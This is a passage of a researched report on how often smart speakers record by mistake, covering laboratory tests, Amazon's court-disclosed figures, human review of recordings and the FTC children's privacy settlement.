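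*The Smart² Speaker Blocker* (2019) recounts how a journalist found an early review unit of the Google Home Mini sending all audio to Google around the clock. Google fixed the problem by permanently disabling the speaker's touch controls just before it went on sale. The wake-word detector was apparently not to blame. A speaker can start recording in more than one way, and a fault in any of them can cause unwanted recording even when the detector works perfectly. Mitev and colleagues mention another case, a flaw in the Echo that let a malicious skill (an add-on program from an outside developer) listen silently.

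### What the tests cannot exclude

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that a short recording may not produce enough traffic to stand out, so they treat their count of false wakes as a lower bound. In four cases, the camera captured an Amazon or Google speaker lighting up but the history had no entry. In three of those, the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. In one other case, the history had an entry but the camera had captured no light. The researchers found no explanation in the video, and they judged the risk of stealthy recording too small to be significant because the mismatches were so rare.

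A speaker that secretly sent transcripts would be much harder to catch than one that sent audio. At the pace of the television dialogue, a transcript takes up only about 13 bytes a second, which would be hidden among the bursts that an idle speaker sends anyway. The 2019 Echo had little processing power to spare for transcription, but newer Apple devices can do full speech recognition. No researcher has found a speaker secretly sending transcripts, but traffic tests will be less reassuring as devices become more capable.

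A laboratory test also cannot settle what happens in a particular home. Dubois and colleagues reset every speaker to its factory settings and linked it to a new account, which a fair comparison required, so their result has no bearing on the risk Lau and colleagues raised, that somebody might compel a company to listen to a chosen person. Mitev and colleagues excluded devices that an attacker had altered to store sound locally, arguing that such an attack needs spare storage and separate work for each target.

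Software changes can make any of these findings out of date. One threat that Mitev and colleagues set out to detect is an update that unexpectedly turns on a microphone. Google now offers Gemini for Home on the Home Mini that Dubois and colleagues tested, so their result may describe software that the speaker no longer runs. Updates can also help the owner. When the Northeastern laboratory repeated its work with more voices and more speakers, every maker's devices still recorded by mistake, but much less than a year earlier.

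No test can remove all doubt, since a company could in principle behave well whenever researchers were likely to be watching. That doubt applies equally to phones, laptops and televisions, and it should not count for much against speakers in particular without positive evidence. The evidence so far points to faults and mistaken activations, which are the better ground for criticism.

### Hands-free use

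Defenders weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of voice-operated speakers for people who cannot easily use anything else. *You have interrupted me again!*, a paper on making voice assistants easier for people with dementia to use, describes a resident with multiple sclerosis at Leuchie House, a respite care home. An Alexa device let the resident turn off the bedroom light at night without asking a carer, which the resident said was the first personal autonomy they had regained since the diagnosis.

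*Smart Speakers as an Environmental Control Unit for Severe Motor Dependence* (2024) is a case study of a young man with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which progressively weakens the muscles. He had used his phone only occasionally because it was hard to reach and handle. After his family installed a speaker, he could make calls and do other phone tasks by voice. In *Mainstream Smart Home Technology–Based Intervention to Enhance Functional Independence* (2025), people with complex physical disabilities received door openers and locks, some of which worked by voice.

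Carers benefit too, though not always because of the wake word. *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults* (2026) reports interviews with people looking after relatives with cognitive impairment. One had set up spoken medication reminders and said, "I don’t have to watch over Grandpa all the time." A reminder plays at its set time whether or not the microphone is on, so a muted speaker would still provide this benefit. The same carer also asked the speaker what a medicine was for, which requires the microphone to be on.

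The wake word is an obstacle for some of the people it is supposed to help. *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults*, a 2025 review, found that older people use speakers for reminders, calls, entertainment and conversation, but that wake words and fixed command phrasing make the devices hard for them to use. About 90 percent of people with Parkinson's disease have speech that is quieter and harder to understand, according to *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties* (2026), and some report speaking more slowly, loudly and clearly to get a response. A stricter threshold for detecting the wake word would be hardest on people with weak voices.

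People with disordered speech may also have more false wakes. Dubois and colleagues found that garbled or heavily accented dialogue set off the speakers more often, although they did not test disordered speech. If their finding carries over, somebody with Parkinson's could experience more of both kinds of error than a person with a clear voice.

These accounts come mostly from single cases and small groups, so they cannot show how many owners depend on hands-free control, but they do show that for some people the benefit is far greater than convenience. That is a strong reason to sell speakers with a wake word, but a weaker reason to turn the microphone on by default in every home, since a household that wants a speaker for music and timers gives up only convenience by pressing a button.

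### A button or a phone instead

A muted Echo still accepts voice commands made through the Alexa app or the Alexa Voice Remote, according to Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device’s Microphones On or Off*. Somebody who can hold a remote can therefore use most of what the speaker offers and have a live microphone only when they want one. This would not help somebody like the young man with muscular dystrophy, who struggled to use even a phone.

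A phone that wakes to a spoken phrase relies on the same safeguard as a smart speaker. Apple's 2019 answers covered both the iPhone and the HomePod. According to *Exploring the Utility of Digital Voice Assistants for Primary Care Patients* (2025), 91 percent of American adults carry phones, and the great majority of those phones have a voice assistant. A person who refuses a smart speaker but leaves "Hey Siri" on still has a listening microphone at home, and also takes it to work and to the doctor. Critics who single out speakers should explain why phones are different.

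There are fairly good reasons to worry more about a smart speaker than a phone. Apple's phones are set up to respond to the owner's voice, while a speaker responds to anyone in the room. The second-generation Echo Dot had seven microphones to pick up speech from across a room, so it could capture a dinner conversation much better than a phone in a pocket. An Android owner can also turn off "Hey Google" and lose little, because the phone is usually within reach and Google offers other ways to start its assistant. Even if a phone were just as risky, adding a speaker would still put another microphone in the home.

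Going without a smart speaker does not keep microphones out of a home. Mitev and colleagues point out that smart televisions without voice control are hard to find, and that Google's Nest security system turned out to have a microphone that neither the packaging nor the documentation mentioned. The defence of the wake word assumes that people know which objects in the room can listen, which is at least obvious with a smart speaker.

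### What the defence concedes

No maker claims that the gate is perfect. Amazon, Google and Apple all acknowledge that a similar sound can wake their speakers.

Having admitted this, the companies have to show that speech meant for other people rarely leaves the home, since they cannot say it never does. They have to show this for ordinary homes as well as for laboratory tests with a television playing. They also have to show that the recordings are brief, because a false wake captures whatever people say next. Owners must be able to delete the recordings and any transcripts, and people must be able to find out that they were recorded. The makers point to the light and the history, but only somebody looking at the speaker will see the light, and only people with access to the account can read the history.

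## How often speakers record without being called

Estimates of how often a smart speaker wakes by mistake range from about once a month to almost once an hour. The low figures come from Amazon's internal records, which became public in an American lawsuit, and the high ones from university laboratories that played television to the speakers. Most of the gap comes from what the speakers heard and what each source counted.

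### Where 0.95 an hour comes from

Dubois and colleagues chose television because it provided hundreds of voices, audio they could replay identically, and captions showing what was said when a smart speaker activated. Having people read scripts aloud would have taken too long, and an audiobook usually has a single narrator. They used 12 shows, totaling 217 episodes and just over a million words.

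The speakers stood side by side in a cabinet that kept out other noise. Four were Echo Dots, two each from the second and third generations. The others were a Google Home Mini, a HomePod and, in Boston only, the Invoke, a Harman Kardon speaker that ran Microsoft's assistant Cortana. Echo owners can choose "Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" or "Computer" as the wake word, and the researchers tested all four on both generations. Whenever the camera showed a speaker lighting up, they searched the captions from 20 seconds before to 20 seconds after. If the exact wake word was missing, they counted a false wake, even if the speaker had woken to "Alexandria".

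Dubois and colleagues report "cases of 0.95 misactivations per hour" in their abstract. This is the highest rate among 132 combinations of speaker, wake word and show, not an average. It is based on about ten false wakes by a second-generation Echo Dot, set to "Echo", during the teen drama *Riverdale*. On their project page, they attribute the same rate to the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. The paper is the better authority, and its table lists the Google speaker's highest rate as 0.60 an hour, during *The Big Bang Theory*.

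Across all 12 shows, the Invoke and the older Echo Dot set to "Echo" had the highest averages, at 0.40 false wakes an hour, followed by the HomePod at 0.38. Echo Dots set to "Alexa" must have averaged less, because their worst shows caused 0.38 an hour on the older model and 0.18 on the newer one.

Even the older Echo Dot's rate of 0.40 false wakes per hour (53 in 134 hours of material) is probably too high for a household that hears each programme once. The researchers played everything twice and counted each distinct false wake once, whether it happened in one playing or both. If each had happened in only one playing, the average rate for a single playing would be half that, about 0.20. Most false wakes did not recur reliably, so the lower figure is probably closer.

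These results come from Boston. In London, the same shows woke nearly every device less often. Few false wakes occurred in both cities, with none for most of the Amazon configurations and five for the Google speaker. These differences could have come from different software for the British market or a different room.

### How long they last and whether they recur

Most false wakes were short. The researchers timed how long the light stayed on, and the longest median was four seconds, on the HomePod and on the older Echo Dot set to "Alexa" or "Computer". One in ten false wakes lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod and at least nine on the Google Home Mini. At the pace of the television dialogue, four seconds takes in about nine words, which rarely reveal much, and ten seconds takes in about 22, which can include a diagnosis or a name.

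To see whether the same sound would wake a speaker again, the researchers took each passage that had caused a false wake and replayed it ten more times, or twice for the Invoke because its service went down. Most false wakes occurred in fewer than a quarter of all rounds. A minority recurred consistently, including about a fifth of those on the Google Home Mini, which occurred in more than three quarters of rounds.

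The same audio can give different results each time it is played because it reaches the detector slightly changed. The loudspeaker turns a digital recording into sound, the microphones turn it back into numbers, and each conversion adds a little noise. Schönherr and colleagues point out that the detector also divides the sound into slices at slightly different places each time. These differences don't matter for a sound that scores well below the threshold, but one that scores 0.56 on the first playing could score 0.58 on the second. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues opened had a threshold of 0.57, so only the second playing would start a recording.

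Dubois and colleagues read the captions aloud themselves and in many cases could not reproduce the false wake, so an owner who repeats a sentence to find out why the speaker lit up will often learn nothing.

The Echo Dots also woke less often in the February 2020 replays than in November. The researchers suspected that Amazon was adapting its detector to what the devices heard, perhaps by building profiles of the voices, but they could not confirm it. An ordinary software update might also explain the drop.

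### The "19 times a day" headline

In February 2020, Dubois and colleagues published preliminary findings, including that each device averaged between 1.5 and 19 activations a day. The higher number spread quickly. For example, the CBS News headline *Smart Speakers Can Accidentally Start Recording Up To 19 Times Per Day* would lead most readers to expect 19 recordings a day in their own homes.

The "day" in this finding was 24 hours of uninterrupted television. Nineteen false wakes in 24 hours is about 0.8 an hour, so a household that watched for three hours a day would have had two or three a day on the worst device. The team then improved its analysis and replaced the preliminary findings in July 2020. The highest average fell to 0.40 an hour, or fewer than ten in 24 hours of television and about one during three hours of viewing.

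The press also reported recordings of up to 43 seconds, based on the preliminary findings. The researchers later classed these as outliers because each occurred in only one experiment.

### A wider range of sounds

Schönherr and colleagues ran a similar test in Germany at about the same time, with 11 speakers from eight manufacturers and more kinds of audio. They placed the speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and taped a light sensor over each indicator light. They played 24-hour samples of five American television series, four nightly newscasts, three collections of people reading aloud, and recordings of real dinner parties, each held in a home with two hosts and two guests.

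They played each sample twice, then replayed every suspected false wake ten times to confirm it. Two reviewers checked the video separately and excluded any case where someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" or "computerized". This rule was stricter than Dubois and colleagues' rule, which would have counted "Alexander" as a false wake. The table shows the number of false wakes for the English-language speakers, with hourly rates calculated from the totals.

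| Wake word | Television (120 hours) | News (96 hours) | Reading aloud (72 hours) | Dinner parties (24 hours) | All, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 31 | 22 | 46 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Computer | 31 | 9 | 37 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Amazon | 38 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 0.21 |
| Echo | 18 | 4 | 21 | 0 | 0.14 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 3 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Hey Siri | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Cortana or Hey Cortana | 94 | 44 | 59 | 1 | 0.63 |

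Cortana had the highest rate in this test and tied for the highest in Boston, so its poor ranking is fairly secure, but the other rankings are not. Siri woke about once in 60 hours of television in this test, while the HomePod in Boston woke more than 20 times as often. Part of the difference probably comes from the replays. Schönherr and colleagues found that false wakes were less repeatable on the Apple speaker than on Amazon's and Google's, and a false wake that never recurred in ten replays would not have been counted. Differences in shows and software may explain some of the rest. Neither study is a sound basis for choosing a speaker in 2026.

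Speech caused nearly all the false wakes. Six hours of environmental noise produced none on any speaker, although a ringing phone in *New Girl* set off "Amazon" and a car horn in *The Simpsons* set off "Alexa". Male and female voices woke the speakers about equally often. Language mattered more for some wake words. Episodes of *Modern Family* woke the speaker set to "Computer" nine times in English and once in German. German weather forecasts can wake a speaker set to "Amazon", because "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") sounds similar, and the Chinese for "big brother", *dàgē*, often wakes speakers set to "Echo".

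In about half the cases, the company's servers also mistook the sound for the wake word. Microsoft's servers were much better at catching errors, letting through only 8 of Cortana's 197, not counting the dinner parties. The split between errors caught and missed is approximate because the researchers inferred it mostly from how long the speaker's light stayed on.

### Finding trigger phrases from their sounds

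Playing television to a speaker finds false wakes only by chance. Schönherr and colleagues also looked for them systematically, by calculating how closely other words resemble each wake word. They began with a pronouncing dictionary, which spells out more than 130,000 English words as sequences of phones, the separate sounds of speech. They then counted the changes needed to turn the wake word into another word:

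distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) ÷ N

S is the number of sounds replaced, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of sounds in the wake word. The small letters are weights that set how much each kind of change counts. To choose them, the researchers had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers, noted which words woke the speakers, and searched for the weights that best placed those words near the top of the list. For real conversation, they settled on 1.46 for a replaced sound, 1.30 for a missing one and 0.24 for an extra one. A detector is apparently much less affected by extra sounds than by missing or altered ones.

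"A lesson" is one of the phrases that woke an Echo set to "Alexa". "Alexa" has six sounds, roughly uh-l-e-k-s-uh. "A lesson" lacks the k and adds an n, so its distance is (1.30 + 0.24) ÷ 6, or about 0.26. The researchers refined the calculation by giving each sound its own weight, so that swapping one vowel for another adds less to the distance than swapping a vowel for a consonant.

The refined measure helped to find words that wake a speaker by accident. Of the 100 words closest to "Computer", 32 woke the speaker, as did 24 of the 100 closest to "Alexa". The researchers then used the measure to find the 300 sequences of one, two or three words in the dinner party transcripts that were closest to each wake word, and had synthetic voices speak them to the device. "All acts of" was mistaken for "Alexa", "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon" and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri". Of the 300 phrases tested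 for each wake word, 38 woke the device for "Computer", 22 for "Alexa", four for "Hey Siri" and one for "OK Google".

Similar sounds explain only some false wakes. The 50,000 words produced 826 triggers, and only 255 of them fitted the model well enough for the researchers to use in setting the weights. Dubois and colleagues found that some phrases in the captions of their repeatable cases clearly resembled the wake word, such as "pickle" for "Echo" or "hey, Charity" for "Hey Siri", but others barely did, such as "I messed up" for "Alexa". They concluded that accent, tone, background music and room acoustics all contributed. Speakers also missed real wake words. "Computer" occurred 60 times in the captions, and only 12 of these woke a speaker.

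### The same phrases in human voices

People vary more than synthetic voices in how they say a phrase. Siegert's 2021 paper *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant* tested the 89 accidental triggers that Schönherr and colleagues had found for Amazon's four wake words. Volunteers recorded the phrases at home, most of them on laptops. After discarding poor recordings, Siegert played 5,251 samples from 76 people to a third-generation Echo Dot. Of these, 150 samples, just under 3 percent, woke it. They came from 35 phrases, including "collection", "commuter" and "gecko".

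Twenty-two people never woke the speaker, while 25 woke it between three and eight times each. Age, sex, native language, recording quality and speaking speed did not explain the difference. The people whose voices woke the Echo varied their pitch more. This surprised Siegert, because people usually speak to machines in a flatter voice, and one might expect a detector to respond more to that.

Most of the volunteers were not native English speakers, and they recorded the phrases in isolation, so the 3 percent figure may not apply to fluent conversation. Still, a list of trigger phrases shows only which sounds can wake a speaker under the right conditions. Saying "commuter" near an Echo set to "Computer", for example, will usually do nothing.

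### What the newest test can and cannot say

The speakers in these tests date from 2020 or earlier, and when the Northeastern laboratory repeated its tests about a year later, it found much less accidental recording.

*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) still described false wakes as "a persistent challenge" in September 2026. The researchers, who work for Samsung in California, tested a filter on 3,667 interactions from a commercial voice assistant, of which people had labelled 1,309 (36 percent) as unintended. That figure can't be taken as the share of recordings that a speaker makes by mistake, because the sample leans heavily towards difficult audio. Only 100 of the 2,358 intended requests were free of noise, mispronunciation or similar problems. The filter also used the movement of the device and the app on its screen, so many of the interactions probably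 came from phones.

The Samsung researchers' results show how hard it is to recognise a false wake after the event. Television dialogue can produce a complete and sensible transcript, with nothing in the text to show whether anyone was addressing the assistant. Before adding their own correction method, the researchers tested a large language model that had the transcript, sound features and contextual details. At one setting, it caught 55 percent of the unintended activations but wrongly rejected 21 percent of the difficult genuine requests. A stricter setting halved the wrong rejections but caught only 25 percent of the unintended activations. If Amazon depends on automatic checks like this to count its false wakes, it may miss a large share of them.

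### Amazon's figures

Amazon's figures appear in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 31 March in *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit over recordings made by Alexa devices. Judge Robert Lasnik gives four of them:

- An Alexa device makes about 2.4 million decisions a month on whether it has heard the wake word.
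- It gets about one in a million of these wrong by waking when it should not.
- The plaintiffs' evidence suggests an average of one to three false wakes per device per month.
- About one recording in 100 results from a false wake.

The figures are not neutral measurements, because at this stage of a case a judge has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, here the plaintiffs. The first two come from an exhibit about Amazon's decision not to describe false wakes to the public as "very rare", because most people would eventually experience one. According to the plaintiffs, Amazon called them "exceedingly rare" internally. The order does not specify how Amazon identified a false wake, or which years or models the figures cover.

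The figures are consistent. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 2.4 million decisions a month is close to one a second. At one error per million decisions, a device would wake falsely 2.4 times a month, which is within the plaintiffs' range. If those false wakes are one in 100 of all recordings, the average device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day.

Eight requests a day is plausible for a device that several people use. It is about twice the rate in the 2019 survey by Malkin and colleagues, where the median owner made about 130 requests a month. If one in 100 of those were a false wake, that owner would have 1.3 a month, again inside the range. The survey is independent of Amazon, but it also covered Google speakers and gives only the number of recordings, not the share that were mistakes.

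"One in a million" and "one in 100" therefore describe roughly the same number of errors. The first sounds far smaller because the million includes every second of the night, when the detector only has to register that nobody is speaking. The second is more useful to the owner because it measures the share of the voice history that the household never meant to create.

At 2.4 false wakes a month, occurring at random, a device would have about a nine in ten chance of at least one in a given month. Over a year it would have about 29. At four seconds each, these would add up to roughly two minutes of sound, mostly sentence fragments. A home with three speakers would have three times as much, unless the same sound woke more than one.

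Some homes can also have many more false wakes than the average. The judge observed that, given Amazon's description of how false wakes happen, a household could have them daily or more often if someone there is called Alexa or drives a Lexus. Siegert's results suggest that some voices are more likely than others to trigger the device.

### Reconciling the laboratory with the home

Three hours of television a day comes to about 90 hours a month. At the laboratory rate of 0.95 false wakes an hour, a speaker in a household that watches that much would wake by mistake about 85 times a month, some 35 times as often as Amazon's figures imply. The gap shrinks as the laboratory rate is adjusted to better match what an ordinary Echo would hear.

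| Basis for the estimate | False wakes per hour | In 90 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Echo Dot set to "Echo", worst show | 0.95 | 85 | Dubois and colleagues |
| The same speaker, all 12 shows | 0.40 | 36 | Dubois and colleagues |
| Newer Echo Dot set to "Alexa", five television series | 0.26 | 23 | Schönherr and colleagues |
| The same speaker, dinner parties | 0.04 | 4 | Schönherr and colleagues |
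| Average Alexa device, whole month | not applicable | 2.4 | US District Court for the Western District of Washington |

Replacing the worst show with the average of all 12 removes more than half of the 85. Switching to the newer Echo Dot and the wake word "Alexa" brings the total down to 23. Using dinner-party recordings, the closest thing in either study to a family talking at home, brings it down to four. People at dinner say fewer words per hour than actors do, and their voices aren't mixed with music. But the dinner-party estimate is based on a single false wake in 24 hours, and the same speaker could easily have had none or four in that time by chance.

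The comparison with television alone still leaves a tenfold gap, 23 against 2.4. Amazon's average would match the 2020 television rate if the typical Alexa device picked up about 20 minutes of television dialogue a day and nothing else triggered it. That is low for a speaker in a living room but believable as an average over all devices, since many are in kitchens, bedrooms and offices, and some go days without picking up any speech. Even in rooms with a television, few devices will be a metre from its loudspeaker, where the German team put theirs.

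The age of the devices may also explain part of the difference. Dubois and colleagues tested theirs in late 2019 and early 2020, and detectors have probably improved since. The size of this effect is unclear because the order gives no date for Amazon's error rate.

Amazon and the laboratories counted false wakes differently, which could make Amazon's figure either higher or lower than theirs. Amazon's public definition includes somebody saying "Alexa" on television, which both laboratories left out, so that should raise its count. But the laboratories counted every time the light came on, while Amazon may have counted only the wakes it could identify as mistakes. If its figure covered only the false wakes its servers caught, and the servers miss about half, as Schönherr and colleagues found, the true average would be nearer five a month than 2.4.

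The best estimate for an Echo set to "Alexa" is a few false wakes a month in a home with ordinary conversation. Based on the 2020 tests, the number could be 20 or more if the speaker is near a television for hours every evening, though it is probably lower with current software. There is no comparable company figure for Google or Apple speakers, and laboratory results differ too much, especially for the HomePod, to provide an estimate.

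### Do hundreds of millions add up?

The order also mentions evidence of "hundreds of millions" of false wakes since Alexa was introduced. That total fits the monthly rate only if it is a minimum.

Amazon said in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa, according to Schönherr and colleagues. If all were in use, at 2.4 false wakes a month they would produce 240 million every month. Many are probably unused, and the total includes products such as headphones that people do not leave on all day. If only a quarter were active and each had one false wake a month, the bottom of the plaintiffs' range, they would still produce 300 million a year, or close to two billion between the start of 2020 and the date of the order, not counting devices sold after 2019.

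At two false wakes per device per month, half a billion false wakes would take 250 million device-months. Over the eleven years or so since the first Echo, that is an average of fewer than two million devices in use, far below the actual number.

Either the monthly average is much too high or the total is incomplete. An incomplete total seems more likely, because the survey by Malkin and colleagues independently supports about as many recordings as the monthly average implies. The total may cover only some customers or years, or only the false wakes that somebody at Amazon identified. The plaintiffs have also used a larger number. In July 2025, the trade news site Biometric Update reported their allegation that Alexa devices had recorded bits of "billions of conversations" beyond the commands meant for them. This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but one to three false wakes a month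 would add up to billions.

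## What happens to recordings made by mistake

How much a few false wakes a month matter depends on what the company does with the recordings. Amazon's practice is the best documented, because two American court cases revealed details of how it stored, used and deleted Alexa recordings.

### From the speaker to the account

If an Echo mistakes a word for "Alexa" while a woman at dinner is describing her mother's dementia, it streams her next few words to Amazon. In its FAQs as of May 2026, Amazon does not promise to delete the second or two of audio it has already received, even if cloud verification rejects the false wake. It does say there that owners can play and delete recordings of false wakes in their Alexa history.

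Amazon probably stores recordings from false wakes even when its servers detect the mistake. In 2020, Dubois and colleagues found a history entry for nearly every false wake on the Amazon and Google speakers they tested, while Schönherr and colleagues found that the servers rejected about half. If Amazon had discarded the rejected half, its histories would have been missing many more entries. The plaintiffs in *Garner* accuse Amazon of keeping and using such recordings even after confirming that nobody was talking to Alexa.

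If the servers make the same mistake as the speaker, Amazon's software turns the woman's words into text and tries to act on them. Usually the words make no sense as a request, so nothing happens. In 2018, however, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon explained that the device had woken to a word that sounded like "Alexa" and then misheard background talk as a request to send a message, the name of a contact and a confirmation. Such a long chain of errors must be very rare.

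A transcript could also reach outside companies through Amazon's ordinary handling of requests. When a request does not name a particular skill, Amazon may send its content, which can include the transcript, to several skills to find the one best able to answer. Amazon does not exempt accidental requests, so the transcript of a false wake could presumably be sent too if it read like a request. The skill's developer can keep its own copy even if the owner later deletes the transcript at Amazon.

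Taking a speaker offline does not always prevent its recordings from being uploaded. Some Echo models can carry out simple commands, such as switching on a light, without an internet connection, and they send Amazon the recordings of those commands once they reconnect.

Accidental recordings accumulate in the account if nobody deletes them. At 2.4 false wakes a month, the rate that Amazon's own figures imply, someone who had owned one Echo for five years and never changed the settings would have about 140 accidental recordings among some 14,000 others. Owners can review every entry, but few will go through thousands of requests for music and timers to find the accidental recordings.

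### Three companies, three defaults

Google and Apple do not keep audio unless the user agrees, so less of an accidental recording stays on their servers. The table compares their stated practices for Google Assistant and Siri with Amazon's for Alexa.

| | Amazon | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, by default | Kept until the owner deletes it | Not saved | Not stored |
| Transcript, by default | Kept until the owner deletes it | May stay in the account's history, depending on settings | May stay for up to two years under a random identifier |
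| Choices | Delete everything after 3 or 18 months, or save no audio and keep transcripts for 30 days | Opt in to saving audio, or turn off the written history | Opt in to sharing audio |
| Human review | A very small sample, unless the owner opts out | Only audio the user has agreed to save | Only audio the user has agreed to share |
| Date of the company's statement | FAQs, May 2026 | Undated help pages | Undated privacy page, and a January 2025 statement |

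If a smart speaker accidentally records a woman discussing her mother's diagnosis at dinner, the transcript matters nearly as much to her as the audio, because it can include the diagnosis. The audio also captures her voice, her tone and other sounds in the room, which make it easier to work out who was speaking. A company that deletes the audio but keeps the transcript therefore removes only part of the intrusion, and the transcript is easier to search than the audio.

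Owners who choose Amazon's strictest setting, "don't save recordings", lose voice ID (Alexa's version of a voice profile) because Amazon deletes the stored models of their voices. Amazon also deletes all the recordings it already holds for the account, so an owner can use this one setting to clear out years of false wakes.

### The people who listened

Human review became widely known in 2019. That April, Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon workers were reviewing Alexa recordings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023). Employees and contractors, from Boston to Romania, transcribed and labelled clips to train the software to make fewer mistakes. Some reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a shift. They had to transcribe a clip even when the device had started recording by accident, and one person told Bloomberg that a reviewer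 might get up to 100 such clips a day. Two workers believed they had heard a sexual assault.

In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor who transcribed Dutch. In 153 of them, nobody had said the wake word. The journalists heard bedroom conversations, parents talking to their children and business calls. Some clips contained enough detail, such as an address, for the journalists to find the people recorded and play them the clips. Later that month, a contractor told the Guardian that reviewers of Siri recordings regularly heard medical consultations, apparent drug deals and couples having sex. The contractor said the Apple Watch and the HomePod made the most accidental recordings.

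False wakes made up about 15 percent of the VRT recordings and perhaps a tenth of those a Bloomberg source reviewed each day, far more than the one in 100 in the *Garner* evidence. The most likely reason is that reviewers did not get a random sample, since a company learns most from audio that its software handled badly, such as false wakes. Leaked recordings may also overstate the problem, because a worried contractor has reason to pass on the worst. Either way, reviewers seem to have heard accidental recordings more often than their share of all recordings would suggest.

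The risk to any one household was still small. Google said that its reviewers listened to about 0.2 percent of recordings. If that share applied to a device that made 240 recordings a month, and 15 percent of the reviewed clips were false wakes, a reviewer would hear one of the household's accidental recordings about every 14 months. If the company chose clips at random, it would be about every 17 years. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from Google and Amazon. Across tens of millions of speakers, however, even the lower rate would mean that reviewers heard well over a hundred thousand accidental recordings a month.

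All three companies defended human review of recordings as necessary for improving speech recognition, and then changed how they did it. Google paused reviews in the European Union and later limited them to people who agreed again to let it save their audio. Apple suspended its programme worldwide at the start of August, apologised at the end of the month and made participation opt-in. It also said that only its own employees would listen and that they would try to delete any recording they recognised as a false wake. Amazon kept reviews on by default and added an opt-out setting, which Alexa owners have to know about to use.

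The data protection authority in Hamburg, where Google has its German headquarters, acted within weeks of the VRT report. On 1 August 2019, it opened proceedings to bar Google for three months from having people evaluate Assistant recordings. Google's main European regulator is in Ireland, so Hamburg relied on an emergency power in EU law that lets another national authority take temporary measures to protect people in its own territory. The order would have applied only in Germany, but Google responded by promising not to transcribe recordings anywhere in the EU for at least three months. Hamburg did not fine Google in these proceedings. It also urged the regulators responsible for Amazon and Apple to look at those companies' practices.

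### Who could listen at Amazon

Amazon still has people review some Alexa recordings. Its FAQs give the example of a reviewer noticing that Alexa mistook a request for the weather in Austin for one about Boston. Amazon calls the share it reviews "extremely small", the same phrase it used in 2019, and gives no number.

In the children's case described below, the US Department of Justice alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) that some 30,000 Amazon employees had access to the recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business reason for it. It also alleged that many did not work on Alexa products, even though Amazon's policy was to give employees only the access they needed for their jobs. The government did not claim that all 30,000 played recordings, but access on that scale would have made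 misuse harder to prevent or notice. Bloomberg Law could not establish how many employees had access in 2023.

### The children's case

The Justice Department sued Amazon in May 2023 on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The case followed a 2019 complaint from the Center for Digital Democracy, Fairplay and other advocacy groups, according to EPIC (2023), a privacy organisation. US law lets companies keep personal information about children under 13 only for as long as they reasonably need it, and requires them to delete it if a parent asks.

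More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which gave Amazon their names, birth dates and genders. The government made two main allegations about their voices:

- Amazon kept children's recordings and transcripts forever by default, even after a child had stopped using Alexa for years.
- Until mid-2019, Amazon deleted the audio when a parent asked but kept the transcript and went on using it to improve its products. The text and the play button both vanished from the parent's screen, which suggested that everything had gone.

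Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to children, let parents review what their children had said, and improve speech recognition. The Justice Department answered that responding to a child requires storing a recording for only a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping it forever. It also alleged that Amazon kept the recordings because they were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Amazon introduced automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months in September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information from it.

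Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had consulted the FTC before launching the children's version of Alexa, and that it kept recordings until parents deleted them so that parents could see how their children used the service. Amazon did not address the transcripts in this reply.

A judge in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington approved the settlement on 19 July 2023 (*Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*, 2023). Amazon paid $25 million, about $31 for each child with a profile. The company's annual revenue is more than $380 billion, so it takes in that much in roughly 35 minutes. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them, although Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, describes the payment as a penalty for violating child privacy laws.

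The required changes probably matter more than the money. Amazon must find children's profiles that have gone unused for 18 months and delete the personal information in them within 90 days, unless a parent objects or the child uses the profile again. It must delete any customer's voice recordings on request, whether the customer is an adult or a child, and the order defines a recording to include its full transcript. It may not mislead customers about what it keeps or who has access. Every year for ten years, a vice president responsible for Alexa must certify to the FTC that the company is complying.

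The rule about unused profiles covers only profiles that Amazon knows belong to children, so it does little for a child whom a parent's Echo records by accident. After a false wake, the recording goes into the parent's account. The parent can ask Amazon to delete it, but has to find it first.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting an Alexa recording now also deletes its transcript, according to Amazon's FAQs. The company warns that deletion can take some time and that it may keep using the data to personalise Alexa's responses until then. It may also keep copies stripped of identifying details. Customers who delete by voice should check the result, because Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may not carry out such requests correctly.

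Deleting a recording also does not undo training that has already used it. The 2023 order lets Amazon keep using a system that learned from a recording it has since deleted, and forbids only using deleted data to build or improve anything afterwards. This is a practical compromise, because one person's few seconds of speech are hard to remove from a model trained on an enormous number of clips. But an owner who wants to keep an accidental recording out of training has to act before Amazon uses it, and Amazon does not tell owners when that is.

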